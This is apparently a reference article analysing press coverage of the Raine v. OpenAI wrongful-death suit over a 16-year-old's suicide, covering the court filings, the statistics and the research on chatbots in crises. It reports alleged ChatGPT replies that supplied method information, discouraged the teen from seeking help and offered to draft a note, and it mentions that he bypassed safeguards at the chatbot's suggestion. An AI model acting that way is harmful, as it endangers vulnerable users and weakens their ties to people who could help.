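# Media coverage of the Raine case and the public reaction to it

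## The Raine case and the article that first reported it

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a wrongful-death lawsuit in California over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked with the chatbot ChatGPT for months about ending his life. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed it on 26 August 2025 against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at The New York Times, broke the story in *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025), which described the suit as the first known wrongful-death case against OpenAI. *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims*, from the news site 404 Media, credited Hill with the first report.

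ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, meaning that it converses on any subject and its maker does not sell it mainly as a friend or therapist. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, maintains a personal relationship with its user. Legal definitions of companion chatbots vary, and some include general-purpose chatbots. The Raine case falls between the two categories because Adam came to use a general-purpose chatbot as a confidant. The Times's summary of Hill's article describes the wider trend of people turning to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support before it mentions Adam.

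### Adam Raine and the lawsuit

Adam lived in Orange County, California, the third of four children. His father is a hotel executive and his mother a social worker and therapist. Friends told Hill that he was a prankster who loved basketball, anime, video games and dogs, and some of them at first thought the news of his death was one of his jokes. *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from his parents' lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, adds that he read avidly and was considering a medical career.

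In his first year of high school, he lost his place on the basketball team for disciplinary reasons. In the autumn of 2024, a long-standing bowel condition flared up, and he moved to an online programme to finish his second year at home. He began staying up late and sleeping into the day. But his family also remembered that his grades rose, that he went to the gym with his brother almost every night, and that he was looking forward to going back to school.

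Adam first used ChatGPT as a study aid. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, dated his regular use to September 2024 and described questions about geometry, chemistry, history, politics and university admissions. 404 Media reported that he started in early 2024, but the September date fits better with Hill's account, in which Adam took up the chatbot around the time he moved to online school. His ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. He signed up for a paid account in January 2025.

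At the end of November, Hill reported, Adam wrote to ChatGPT that he felt emotionally numb and saw no meaning in life, and it replied with sympathy and encouragement. In January he asked about suicide methods, and it supplied information. From March he attempted suicide several times. One Saturday that month he wrote to the chatbot, "You're my only friend, to be honest," a line Tuquero quotes from the portions of the transcripts that Adam's family provided. His family found him withdrawn in his last weeks. He died on 11 April 2025 and left no note.

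Adam's parents did not know about any of this. Matthew Raine opened his son's phone thinking that text messages or social media might explain the death. He found the explanation, or part of it, in the ChatGPT app, which keeps a list of past conversations. He read them for hours and told his wife that Adam had been "best friends with ChatGPT". After reading the conversations herself, she concluded that ChatGPT had killed him.

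The Raines had set up a foundation in Adam's name to help other bereaved families pay for funerals. After reading his chat logs, they changed its focus to warning families about the technology. A friend suggested a lawsuit and put them in touch with Meetali Jain, who directs the Tech Justice Law Project. Her organisation had already helped a Florida mother sue Character.AI, a role-playing chatbot service, after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss that case. Jain filed the Raines' suit together with Edelson, a Chicago firm that has spent two decades on privacy class actions against technology companies.

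The Raines filed their complaint in San Francisco Superior Court as case number CGC-25-628528. They are suing for themselves and for Adam's estate, and they name Altman individually as a defendant. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI gave GPT-4o features meant to make users psychologically dependent on it. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, they also allege that OpenAI rushed the model to market despite clear safety issues. The lawyers said they expected to show a jury evidence that the company's own safety team had objected to the launch and that Ilya Sutskever, one of its leading researchers, had quit over it, but the press release includes no proof of these claims.

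OpenAI denies responsibility. In its formal reply to the complaint in November 2025, the company argued that Adam had shown risk factors for self-harm for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times.

### What the article rests on

Hill published on the day of the filing and had already interviewed the family at length, so she must have had access to the Raines before the suit became public. Most of what she reports about Adam himself comes from his parents, one of his sisters and his friends. They are good witnesses to his daily life but, through no fault of their own, weaker witnesses to ChatGPT's effect on him. His parents told Hill that he had seemed more serious than normal, but that they had not realised how much he was suffering until they read the transcripts. When Matthew Raine described a chatbot that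 supported every dark idea and asked his son to keep exploring it, he was interpreting a record he had first read after Adam's death.

Hill did not have the full transcript because the family declined to share it with the Times. She wrote that the exchanges she quoted appeared in the complaint. Lawyers chose those exchanges to support a claim. Even if the quotations are accurate, a reader can't judge from them what came before and after each one, or how typical it was of several months of conversation. Much of the evidence in OpenAI's favour also reached Hill through the family, since it was Matthew Raine who had seen messages repeatedly recommending a help line.

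Hill disclosed this limit in the Times, noting that the examples from the complaint were the ones "which have been quoted here". The syndicated version, the Oman Observer's *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*, includes the family's refusal and the mention of examples in the complaint but lacks those words. Its readers could easily suppose that she had taken her quotations directly from the chat logs.

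Hill's other sources were independent of the family. She quoted five outside experts by name, in child psychiatry, suicide prevention, AI safety and internet law. OpenAI emailed a statement, and a spokeswoman answered a question about when staff may read users' conversations. Hill had also interviewed a member of the company's safety team, whom she did not name, before the Raines sued. That interview is more useful as evidence because the employee was not yet defending the company against this particular claim. She also quoted a Slack message to employees from Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, but did not explain how she obtained it.

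Hill also wrote that no definitive scholarship existed on how companion chatbots affect mental health, and she cited two studies with contrasting results. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, respondents reported largely positive effects, and some said they no longer had suicidal thoughts. In a randomised study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. Neither result is strong evidence about a case like Adam's. The survey relied on users' own reports about a product they had chosen, and the link between heavy use and loneliness could arise because lonely people use chatbots more.

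### How Hill balanced the account

Hill reported that ChatGPT repeatedly recommended that Adam tell someone how he was feeling, but also that it deterred him from seeking help at key moments. The clearest example of the latter came at the end of March, when Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions in his room so that somebody would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT told him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." Around the same time, after an attempt, he asked whether anyone would notice an injury, and ChatGPT's reply included advice on concealing it. He later wrote that he had tried to get his mother to see the mark without saying anything, and that she had not reacted. ChatGPT's response included the words "I see you".

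A teenager who writes that he wants someone to find out is still partly looking for rescue, and one reply that turns him back towards the chatbot may matter more than many referrals to a help line. Counting the helpful and harmful replies would therefore miss what is troubling in these exchanges. This is an argument about how to weigh the replies, though, and we cannot tell from the excerpts what Adam would have done if he had received a different one.

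Some of Hill's details complicate the parents' case. She reported that Adam had learned to get past ChatGPT's safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests and point users in distress to help. She also reported that ChatGPT had given him the idea. The conversations she described were not all about death. Adam talked with the chatbot about philosophy, girls and family arguments, and sent it photographs of pages from novels, which it discussed with him at length.

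Hill wrote that the cause of Adam's death was "impossible to know with certainty". She listed the hours he had spent discussing suicide with a chatbot as one possible factor, alongside his medication, his reading, the isolation of online schooling and the ordinary pressures of being a teenage boy. Jonathan Singer, a suicide-prevention expert at Loyola University Chicago, told her that suicide rarely has a single cause. The article's headline and ending put somewhat more emphasis on the chatbot. The headline calls ChatGPT a friend, much as Adam's father did, and the last sentence gives his parents' belief, which Hill attributes to them, that he would still be alive without it. The Times printed the number of the American crisis line, 988, below the story. People can call or text it.

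The Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of illegally using its copyrighted work to train their chatbots, which both companies deny. Hill disclosed the suit in a parenthesis partway through the article. A reader who distrusts the Times on this subject might reasonably discount its choice of emphasis, but the passages most awkward for OpenAI are harder to discount because they came from OpenAI.

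### Long conversations and the "middle ground"

OpenAI's emailed statement expressed sadness at Adam's death and described its safeguards, such as referrals to crisis lines. It conceded that these work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company did not tell Hill why this happens. One plausible explanation is that a model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so the user's own mood and framing make up a growing share of its input as the exchange gets longer. Whatever the cause, the users who most need the safeguards, such as someone who returns night after night for months, may get less protection than someone who asks a single alarming question.

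The statement was about ChatGPT in general and contained no admission of fault in Adam's case. Simo came closer in her message to staff, telling them that Adam had talked with ChatGPT in the days before his death and that some responses showed "areas where our safeguards did not work as intended". Together, the two passages amount to an admission that the safeguards can fail in long use and did fail, at least in part, with Adam. But Simo referred only to his last days, and the exchanges that Hill quoted go back to March. Neither passage is an admission that a better response would have saved him.

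The safety employee explained why ChatGPT kept talking to users who mentioned suicide. OpenAI had not considered an earlier version of the chatbot sophisticated enough to discuss self-harm responsibly, so when that version detected language about suicide, it gave the number of a crisis line and did not otherwise engage. Experts then advised the company that continued dialogue might support people better. Users also found the abrupt end of the conversation jarring, because they valued being able to use the chatbot as a diary. OpenAI therefore trained ChatGPT to offer resources and keep the conversation going, which the employee called a middle ground.

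This would explain the seemingly contradictory pattern Matthew Raine found on the phone, with help-line messages repeated throughout a conversation that never stopped. According to the employee, OpenAI intended that combination. The Raines' lawyers allege a different motive, that OpenAI built GPT-4o to engage users above all else, mainly through constant validation. Both accounts can be true, since a company may follow expert advice to keep a distressed user talking and also profit from users who keep talking. The employee's account predates the lawsuit, which counts in its favor, but it comes from one unnamed person inside the company.

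The middle ground also depends on somebody acting if the user doesn't use the resources, and Hill found little evidence of this. She wrote that Maria Raine was devastated that no alert had told her that her son's life was in danger. Adam had written to ChatGPT that it was the only one who knew of his attempts, and it thanked him for his trust. Some experts wanted companies to have moderators review the conversations of users who seemed to be in distress, though others could see this as a violation of privacy. When Hill asked when a person at OpenAI might read a conversation, the spokeswoman referred her to a help page that listed four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, at the user's request, for legal reasons, and to improve the model unless the user had opted out. The page did not list a user being in danger. In a later Times article, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025)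 reported that for a time OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

OpenAI told Hill that it had hired a psychiatrist in March, the month before Adam died, to work on model safety, and that it had additional safeguards for minors that were supposed to block instructions for self-harm. It said it was working to make emergency services easier to reach, connect people with trusted contacts, and strengthen protections for teenagers.

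### Hill's other reporting on chatbots

The Raine article was part of a longer line of reporting. Earlier in August 2025, Hill and her colleague Dylan Freedman had written about Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Canada. Over three weeks in May, Brooks became convinced, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and that the future of the world depended on him. Longreads, which recommends long articles from other publications, summarised their analysis in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025). The summary mentions sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when that is inaccurate or harmful. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5, was said to be less sycophantic.

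In that piece, Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of the chatbot Claude at the rival company Anthropic, said that in long conversations chatbots can have difficulty recognising that they have wandered into absurd territory and correcting course. Delusion and suicidal thinking are different conditions, but the weakness she described resembles the one OpenAI conceded a few weeks later in its statement about Adam. Her remark suggests that the weakness was not limited to one company's product.

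The two stories share a theme but rest on different evidence. For the Brooks article, Hill and Freedman analysed the transcript, and Brooks was alive to explain what he had believed at each stage. For the Raine article, Hill had excerpts in a court filing and the recollections of a grieving family. In the second article she drew the connection cautiously, writing that chatbots "may be associated with" episodes of mania or psychosis for some people, and that cases of conversations preceding suicide or violence were rare.

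Hill (2025) reported in a November post that Brooks and six other plaintiffs had sued OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for mental breakdowns and four suicides. She described Brooks as having gone into a "3-week-long delusional spiral with ChatGPT".

Hill was a finalist for a 2026 Gerald Loeb Award, the leading American prize for business journalism. *Finalists named for 2026 Loebs* (Roush, 2026) lists her entry, "A.I. Delusions", as one of three in the explanatory category but does not specify which of her articles it contained. *The 2026 Pulitzer Prize Announcement* (The Pulitzer Prizes, 2026) does not list her among the winners or finalists.

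## What later reporting drew from court papers and chat logs

Other outlets covered the story the day Hill published it. Their reporters generally worked from the complaint and a short comment from OpenAI, without her interviews with Adam's family and friends or her source on the company's safety team. As a result, many readers got the lawyers' account of the conversations with less context than Hill had given.

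### The first week and the phrase "suicide coach"

In a heading in their complaint, the Raines' lawyers described ChatGPT's change from confidant to "suicide coach". Hill did not use the phrase. Courthouse News' *'Suicide coach'* (2025) opened its headline with it, in quotation marks. In the Independent, the headline of Lubin's *A California teen died by suicide. His family says AI coached him* (2025) attributed the claim of coaching to the family, but a photo caption stated that message logs "show" ChatGPT becoming a "suicide coach". The logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but describing that as coaching is the plaintiffs' interpretation.

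The Associated Press was more cautious, using the verb "allege" in the headline of O'Brien and Ortutay's *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (2025). Three weeks later, after Matthew Raine had testified in Congress, the phrase "suicide coach" appeared in an AP headline too, still attributed to the parents, in O'Brien's *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to 'suicide coach,' parents testify* (2025).

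The Courthouse News report contrasts most clearly with Hill's because it is almost entirely a summary of the complaint. It included an argument she had left out, that OpenAI hurried GPT-4o to market to compete with Google and saw its valuation rise from $86 billion to $300 billion. But it quoted no outside expert, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. It mentioned Adam's anxiety but not his medication, his reading or the isolation of online school. It presented ChatGPT's advice to seek help only as an obstacle that Adam got past. The reporter did attribute nearly every claim to the parents, so a careful reader would know whose account it was.

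Ars Technica's *ChatGPT killed my son* (2025) included OpenAI's statement, including its concession about long conversations. But its headline quoted Maria Raine, and a subheading stated as fact that ChatGPT had "isolated" Adam, which the parents have to prove. 404 Media opened with the gravest claims in the lawsuit and attributed them to the lawsuit.

Some early criticism of OpenAI did not depend on whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In *ChatGPT's Drive for Engagement Has a Dark Side*, a Bloomberg column of 29 August, Olson (2025) wrote that nobody could know why he took his own life. In the version that TribLive republished, Olson added that, whatever happened in court, the transcripts were a disturbing glimpse of the dangers of such systems.

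### What the complaint's numbers measure

The lawyers' statistics also spread quickly. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had found 377 messages with self-harm content. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* gives a fuller set of figures, including 213 mentions of suicide by Adam, and the lawyers point out that ChatGPT mentioned it six times as often as he did.

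That sixfold ratio means little without the total number of words on each side, since ChatGPT usually writes far more than its users. Tuquero, who had portions of the transcripts from Adam's family, reported that one reply was 384 words long. The message it answered, as PolitiFact quoted it, has 32. If that difference was typical, ChatGPT used the word "suicide" about half as often per word as Adam did, but one exchange isn't enough to establish what was typical.

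The count also combines replies of opposite kinds. Every message that gave the full name of the American crisis line, the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, added to ChatGPT's total. Those messages probably explain only a modest part of the 1,275, since OpenAI claims little more than 100 referrals to help of any kind. The other mentions could have come in warnings, neutral discussion or encouragement. The count may also leave out some of the worst replies. Hill and the lawyers quote ChatGPT telling Adam not to leave a sign for his family to find, and the quoted words do not include "suicide".

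The figures on flagged messages are more useful because they bear on what OpenAI could have known. The company's moderation software estimates the probability that a message contains self-harm content. According to Edelson PC, it scored 181 of the 377 flagged messages above 50 per cent and 23 of them above 90 per cent. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

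The lawyers present these scores as something OpenAI's systems recorded at the time, but do not explain in the passage how they obtained them. OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, so somebody could have run the messages through it after Adam's death. If the scores date from his lifetime, OpenAI had seen them rise and did not act; if they are later, they show that the company had a tool that could have found the pattern. The last photograph Adam sent, hours before he died, scored zero, which is a serious software failure but also weakens the claim that OpenAI's systems detected the danger he was in that night.

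The complaint's long excerpts are better evidence than its statistics, though the lawyers' descriptions do not always match them. The lawyers present an exchange of 10 March as an example of ChatGPT offering "guidance and encouragement". In the quoted reply, ChatGPT told Adam that he was describing active suicidal ideation and that the "part of you that hesitates is worth listening to". A counsellor might have said much the same, but would also have acted on it. Other excerpts are as bad as the lawyers say. Later that month, after Adam described a difficult conversation with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT told him that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain.

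The lawyers also give two different dates for ChatGPT's offer to help Adam write a note to his parents, placing it five days before his death in one paragraph and the day before his death in another.

### The amended complaint

The Raines' lawyers filed the amended complaint on 22 October 2025. Ostrovsky (2025) explained in TIME's *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* that the amendment changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. The lawyers based the change on OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT's behaviour, now called the Model Spec.

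They describe three stages in OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT. In July 2022 the rules told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. On 8 May 2024, five days before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, new rules told it to give users who discussed suicide a space to feel heard, not to "change or quit the conversation", and not to encourage or enable self-harm. On 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI left suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told ChatGPT to take extra care in risky situations.

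The plaintiffs' one-page summary for journalists, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), claims that the February version "downgraded" the ban on encouraging self-harm. Ostrovsky found that the ban still appeared elsewhere in the document. The change was smaller than the summary suggests, although removing suicide from the list of forbidden content could still have affected how OpenAI trained the model. The 2022 rule covered only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which would not obviously include a user's statement that he felt hopeless.

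Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, told TIME that OpenAI had made an "intentional decision" to put engagement first, and that telling a computer both to keep talking and not to encourage self-harm was bound to cause problems. The rules are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to do, but not of why. The safety employee Hill interviewed gave a different reason, saying that experts had recommended continued dialogue. The two instructions don't contradict each other, since people who answer crisis lines follow both. But a chatbot may be much worse at following both over several months, especially if it tends to agree with its user.

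The lawyers also base an argument on timing. In their summary, they say Adam had a few dozen chats a day with ChatGPT in January, 1.6 per cent of them containing self-harm language. By April he had about 300 a day, and the share was 17 per cent. The lawyers call this a tenfold increase, which is right for the share, but the number of such chats must have grown much more.

The February rules may have contributed to this alarming pattern. But Adam was also becoming more unwell, and he would probably have written more about suicide under the old rules too. The lawyers themselves say ChatGPT was already giving him information about methods in January, so the February change can't explain that failure.

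OpenAI did not respond to TIME's request for comment. According to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*, the company declined to discuss specifics of the case but said it continually refined its systems to protect users.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025), carrying Bloomberg's report, quoted the company's central claim that a full reading of the chat history shows Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". In support, the company said ChatGPT had referred him to help more than 100 times.

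Like the lawyers' 1,275, that figure leaves out what else ChatGPT wrote. The plaintiffs say in their complaint that ChatGPT answered Adam's most explicit messages with gentle suggestions to seek help and then carried on the conversation. The two sides largely agree on this pattern but disagree about whether it protected him.

The two sides also agree on part of Adam's history. OpenAI cited his statements to ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and the complaint quotes him as saying they began when he was about 11. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that the company also said he was taking a medication that could make such thoughts worse. This history makes it harder to treat ChatGPT as the sole cause, but it does not rule out that ChatGPT made his condition worse, and the safeguards exist to protect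 vulnerable users like him.

OpenAI also argued that others had failed to respond to Adam's "obvious signs of distress", and cited his statements that people had ignored his cries for help. What he told a chatbot while severely depressed is good evidence of how alone he felt, but much weaker evidence of what his family and friends noticed or did.

OpenAI's argument about its terms of use drew the angriest response. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* lists the rules OpenAI accused Adam of breaking. Users under 18 need a parent's consent, and nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypass its protections. Users also accept that they rely on it at their own risk. Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act. This argument may help OpenAI in court,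 but it poorly explains what went wrong. A suicidal teenager is unlikely to be deterred by terms of use, and the lawyers allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age as 16.

OpenAI also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which largely protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. It is uncertain how far the law covers text that a company's own chatbot generates.

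Edelson also accused OpenAI of failing to account for Adam's final hours. He said that ChatGPT gave the boy "a pep talk" in those hours and then offered to draft a suicide note. His own complaint gives two dates for that offer, both earlier. The final exchange is disturbing even without the offer, and OpenAI's count of referrals does not address that exchange.

### The transcripts and the memorial list

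On the day it filed its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI published a statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). The company said the original complaint contained "selective portions" of the chats and that its own filing supplied the missing context, including difficult facts about Adam's life. It submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, so reporters could not check either side's selection against them. In an update of 17 December, OpenAI wrote that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

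Tuquero's PolitiFact article of 19 December drew on the court papers, and also on portions of transcript that the family provided and interviews with one of the family's lawyers and with outside experts. This additional material included the 384-word reply ChatGPT gave when Adam called it his only friend. The complaint quotes 39 words of the reply, about a tenth, in which ChatGPT told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything and was still his friend.

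It is hard to imagine a context in which this would be a good thing to tell an isolated teenager. Still, the article quotes no more of the reply than the lawyers did, and it does not tally ChatGPT's responses more widely. Tuquero relied on court records for most of the other exchanges, and the family had chosen which portions to provide, so PolitiFact's reading does not settle OpenAI's complaint about selective quotation.

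The two sides also clashed over evidence from outside the chats. In October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked for a full list of the people who attended Adam's memorial, as Ostrovsky noted in TIME. Critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring had already accused it of overly broad demands for information, and some of the advocacy groups that received those demands called them intimidation.

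OpenAI may have wanted to find witnesses to Adam's state of mind, since it later argued that other people had missed signs of his distress. But a list of everyone at a memorial is a very broad way to look for them, and it means grieving teenagers may face questions from a company's lawyers. In its December update, OpenAI promised to seek only information relevant to the case but did not mention the memorial.

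### The case against the design and the release

OpenAI's critics argue that Adam's death followed from how the company built and released GPT-4o. The Raines' lawyers point to its human-like expressions of empathy, its sycophancy, its replies that invited another message, and a memory feature, on by default, that stored personal details. They argue that together these features made ChatGPT a substitute for people. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed for Allan Brooks, the Canadian whose delusions Hill had covered, makes the same charge in almost the same words, calling ChatGPT "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" by design.

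One piece of evidence for this was an OpenAI report that Tuquero quoted. The report, based on data from before Adam's death, warned that users might form social relationships with the AI, "reducing their need for human interaction". It shows that OpenAI knew of the risk in general terms, but it does not establish the lawyers' allegation that OpenAI wanted users to become dependent.

The complaint also quotes an admission by OpenAI that is weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns a version of GPT-4o released after Adam died on 11 April. OpenAI wrote that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" after an update that it released in late April 2025 and withdrew within days. The version Adam used may have had a milder form of the same fault.

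OpenAI responded in a blog post on the day the Raines sued that it wanted to be helpful and did not aim to hold people's attention (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Fortune reported the company's claim that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and encouraged less emotional reliance, which amounts to a concession that the older model had room for improvement.

The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against technology designed to capture attention, wants a stricter rule. Lizzie Irwin, who works on its policy communications, told PolitiFact that companies should limit chatbots' ability to discuss mental health crises. This would resemble the approach OpenAI had abandoned, partly because users found it jarring.

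The claim that OpenAI rushed the release has more documentary support than the lawyers' first press release offered. According to Edelson PC, Altman moved the launch to 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to present Gemini, and OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week. The lawyers quote an employee as saying that staff planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. They also quote Jan Leike, a safety leader who resigned that month, as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

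The lawyers cite no statement from Ilya Sutskever about why he left and say only that he resigned the day after the launch. Leike's team and the team whose testing time was reportedly cut worked mainly on catastrophic risks, so their complaints are indirect evidence about suicide risk.

The Raines' lawyers infer from a later OpenAI document that the company originally tested GPT-4o with single prompts, on which it scored 100 per cent for handling requests for self-harm instructions. In conversations of several turns, the score fell to 73.5 per cent. OpenAI maintains in its answer to the lawsuit that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release. Both statements could be true if the tests did not resemble the way Adam used the model. He began using ChatGPT regularly about four months after the launch, so OpenAI had time to run the longer tests even if it had skipped them in May.

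### Method and cause in the coverage

Health bodies publish guidance for journalists because detailed or prominent coverage of a suicide can lead to others. The World Health Organization advises journalists not to describe the method, attribute the death to a single cause or use sensational headlines, and to tell readers where to get help.

Hill named several possible factors, so she followed the advice on causes better than most later reporters. Reporters who relied on the complaint were more likely to pass on a single explanation, because a wrongful-death suit has to argue that the defendant caused the death. Headlines made this worse, and the one in Ars Technica included a bereaved mother's accusation.

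Hill's article clearly departs from the guidance on method. The New York Times named the method near the top of the story and printed exchanges in which Adam and ChatGPT discussed it. Courthouse News also included details of the method, and PolitiFact did so months later. Olson described the method in one sentence and cautioned readers about the cause in the next. Most of these outlets published a crisis line, but the Oman Observer's version of Hill's article ended without one.

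Reporting that a chatbot gave a child this information serves the public interest, and leaving it out would have protected OpenAI. But readers did not need the details to understand the failure. Hill had already conveyed it in one sentence, writing that Adam asked for information about specific methods and ChatGPT supplied it.

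## How clinicians, AI safety researchers and readers responded

Jonathan Singer told Hill that suicide rarely has a single cause, which limited what any outside expert could say about Adam. The other clinicians in her article talked about chatbots in general. Shelby Rowe, who directs the Suicide Prevention Resource Center at the University of Oklahoma, told The New York Times that if you ask a chatbot for help, you get empathy, "but you're not going to get help". Crisis centres train their staff to recognise when a caller needs someone to intervene, and a chatbot can't send anyone to help. Bradley Stein, a child psychiatrist, was more positive. He thought chatbots could be "an incredible resource" for young people working through their problems, but called them "really stupid" at recognising when to pass someone on to a person with more expertise.

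Rowe and Stein described the same gap, which also appears in Adam's conversations. ChatGPT often told him to seek help, and when he didn't, nothing further happened. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by staff of the American support service Crisis Text Line, cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. The chatbots had referred them to a crisis line, but none reported using one, and some found the referral distressing. Although the interviewees were adults, their accounts give reason to doubt how much the 100 or more referrals that OpenAI counted protected Adam.

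### Warnings and benefits

Four days after the Raines sued, The Guardian's *‘Sliding into an abyss’* (2025) reported that psychotherapists and psychiatrists were increasingly seeing harms such as emotional dependence, worse anxiety and stronger suicidal thoughts in people who used chatbots for support. But clinicians mostly meet people who are struggling, so they would rarely see anyone a chatbot had helped.

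Others worried about young people's development. Susan Shelmerdine and Matthew Nour wrote in the BMJ that a generation might be learning to bond with systems that lack human-like empathy and care (reported in HT World's *Experts issue warning over AI chatbot mental health impact*, 2025). Moutier, chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, warned in *How A.I. Can Impact Mental Health* (2025) that intense engagement with AI can disrupt mental health. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* pointed out that young people use AI as a therapist or crisis counsellor although nobody designed it for that.

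The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) also recognised that people turn to chatbots because of loneliness, a shortage of providers and an insurance system that leaves many people without care. Stokel-Walker (2025), in *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise*, asked what would happen to these users if somebody turned the chatbots off.

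The psychiatrist Allen Frances argued in the British Journal of Psychiatry that chatbots' ability to engage and validate helps most users with milder disorders but endangers those with severe ones, according to DB Recovery Resources' *Warning*. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. Adam began by asking about geometry, and a chatbot cannot sort users by severity when they sign up.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of 2,000 British adults polled for the charity Mental Health UK in late 2025 had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of these users, 66 per cent found it beneficial and 20 per cent said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11 per cent said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9 per cent said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm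 or suicide. Subtracting the harms from the benefits would not give a valid measure of net benefit, because the same person could have experienced both and a poll can't reach anyone who died.

### Tests of how chatbots respond

Stein had co-written one of two studies by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, that featured in the coverage. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could judge replies to a suicidal patient. It used a standard training exercise with 24 patient remarks, each followed by two possible clinician replies. Each chatbot rated every reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). Its final score measured how far its ratings were from those of expert suicidologists, so a lower score was better.

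GPT-4o, the model Adam later used, scored 45.7, about the same as counsellors with master's degrees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, scoring 36.7 and outperforming professionals who had just finished suicide-intervention training. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, scoring 54.5, close to untrained school staff. All three rated replies more generously than the experts did, GPT-4o by an average of 0.86 points. In research of this kind that Zuromski and colleagues reviewed, chatbots overrated replies that sounded warm or validating even when experts considered them clinically inappropriate. That resembles the problem in Adam's logs, where some of the worst replies were also the most affectionate. But McBain and colleagues acknowledged that recognising a good reply is a different skill from writing one.

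The second RAND study came out on 26 August 2025, the day of Hill's article. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, the researchers graded 30 questions about suicide by how dangerous a direct answer would be, then put each one to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, which produced 9,000 replies. No chatbot directly answered any question in the most dangerous category. In the next most dangerous category, ChatGPT answered directly 78 per cent of the time, slightly more often than it did for low-risk questions (73 per cent).

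Ortutay (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, emphasised that chatbots responded inconsistently below the highest level of risk. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found a similar pattern across four studies, in which chatbots did adequately at the extremes of risk but failed in between.

Ryan McBain, the lead author, told 404 Media that Adam's experiences were consistent with the problems his team had found. That is fair, but the study doesn't reproduce Adam's situation. The team tested GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than the one Adam used, through a service for software developers instead of the ChatGPT app. A "direct" answer also isn't necessarily harmful. Some of the questions were about where to find help, and ChatGPT was reluctant to answer them directly, though a clinician would want it to.

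Annika Schoene, an AI safety researcher at Northeastern University, tested how easily she could get advice on suicide and self-harm from five chatbots. Only Pi, made by Inflection AI, and the free version of ChatGPT fully passed, refusing repeatedly and referring her to a helpline. The paid version of ChatGPT, which Adam had used since January, gave her dangerous information. Hill did not report how many attempts Schoene made, so it is unclear how often the paid version failed. Schoene sent her findings to OpenAI and the other companies in May 2025, after Adam's death but three months before the lawsuit, and told Hill that none had replied.

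### Newer models

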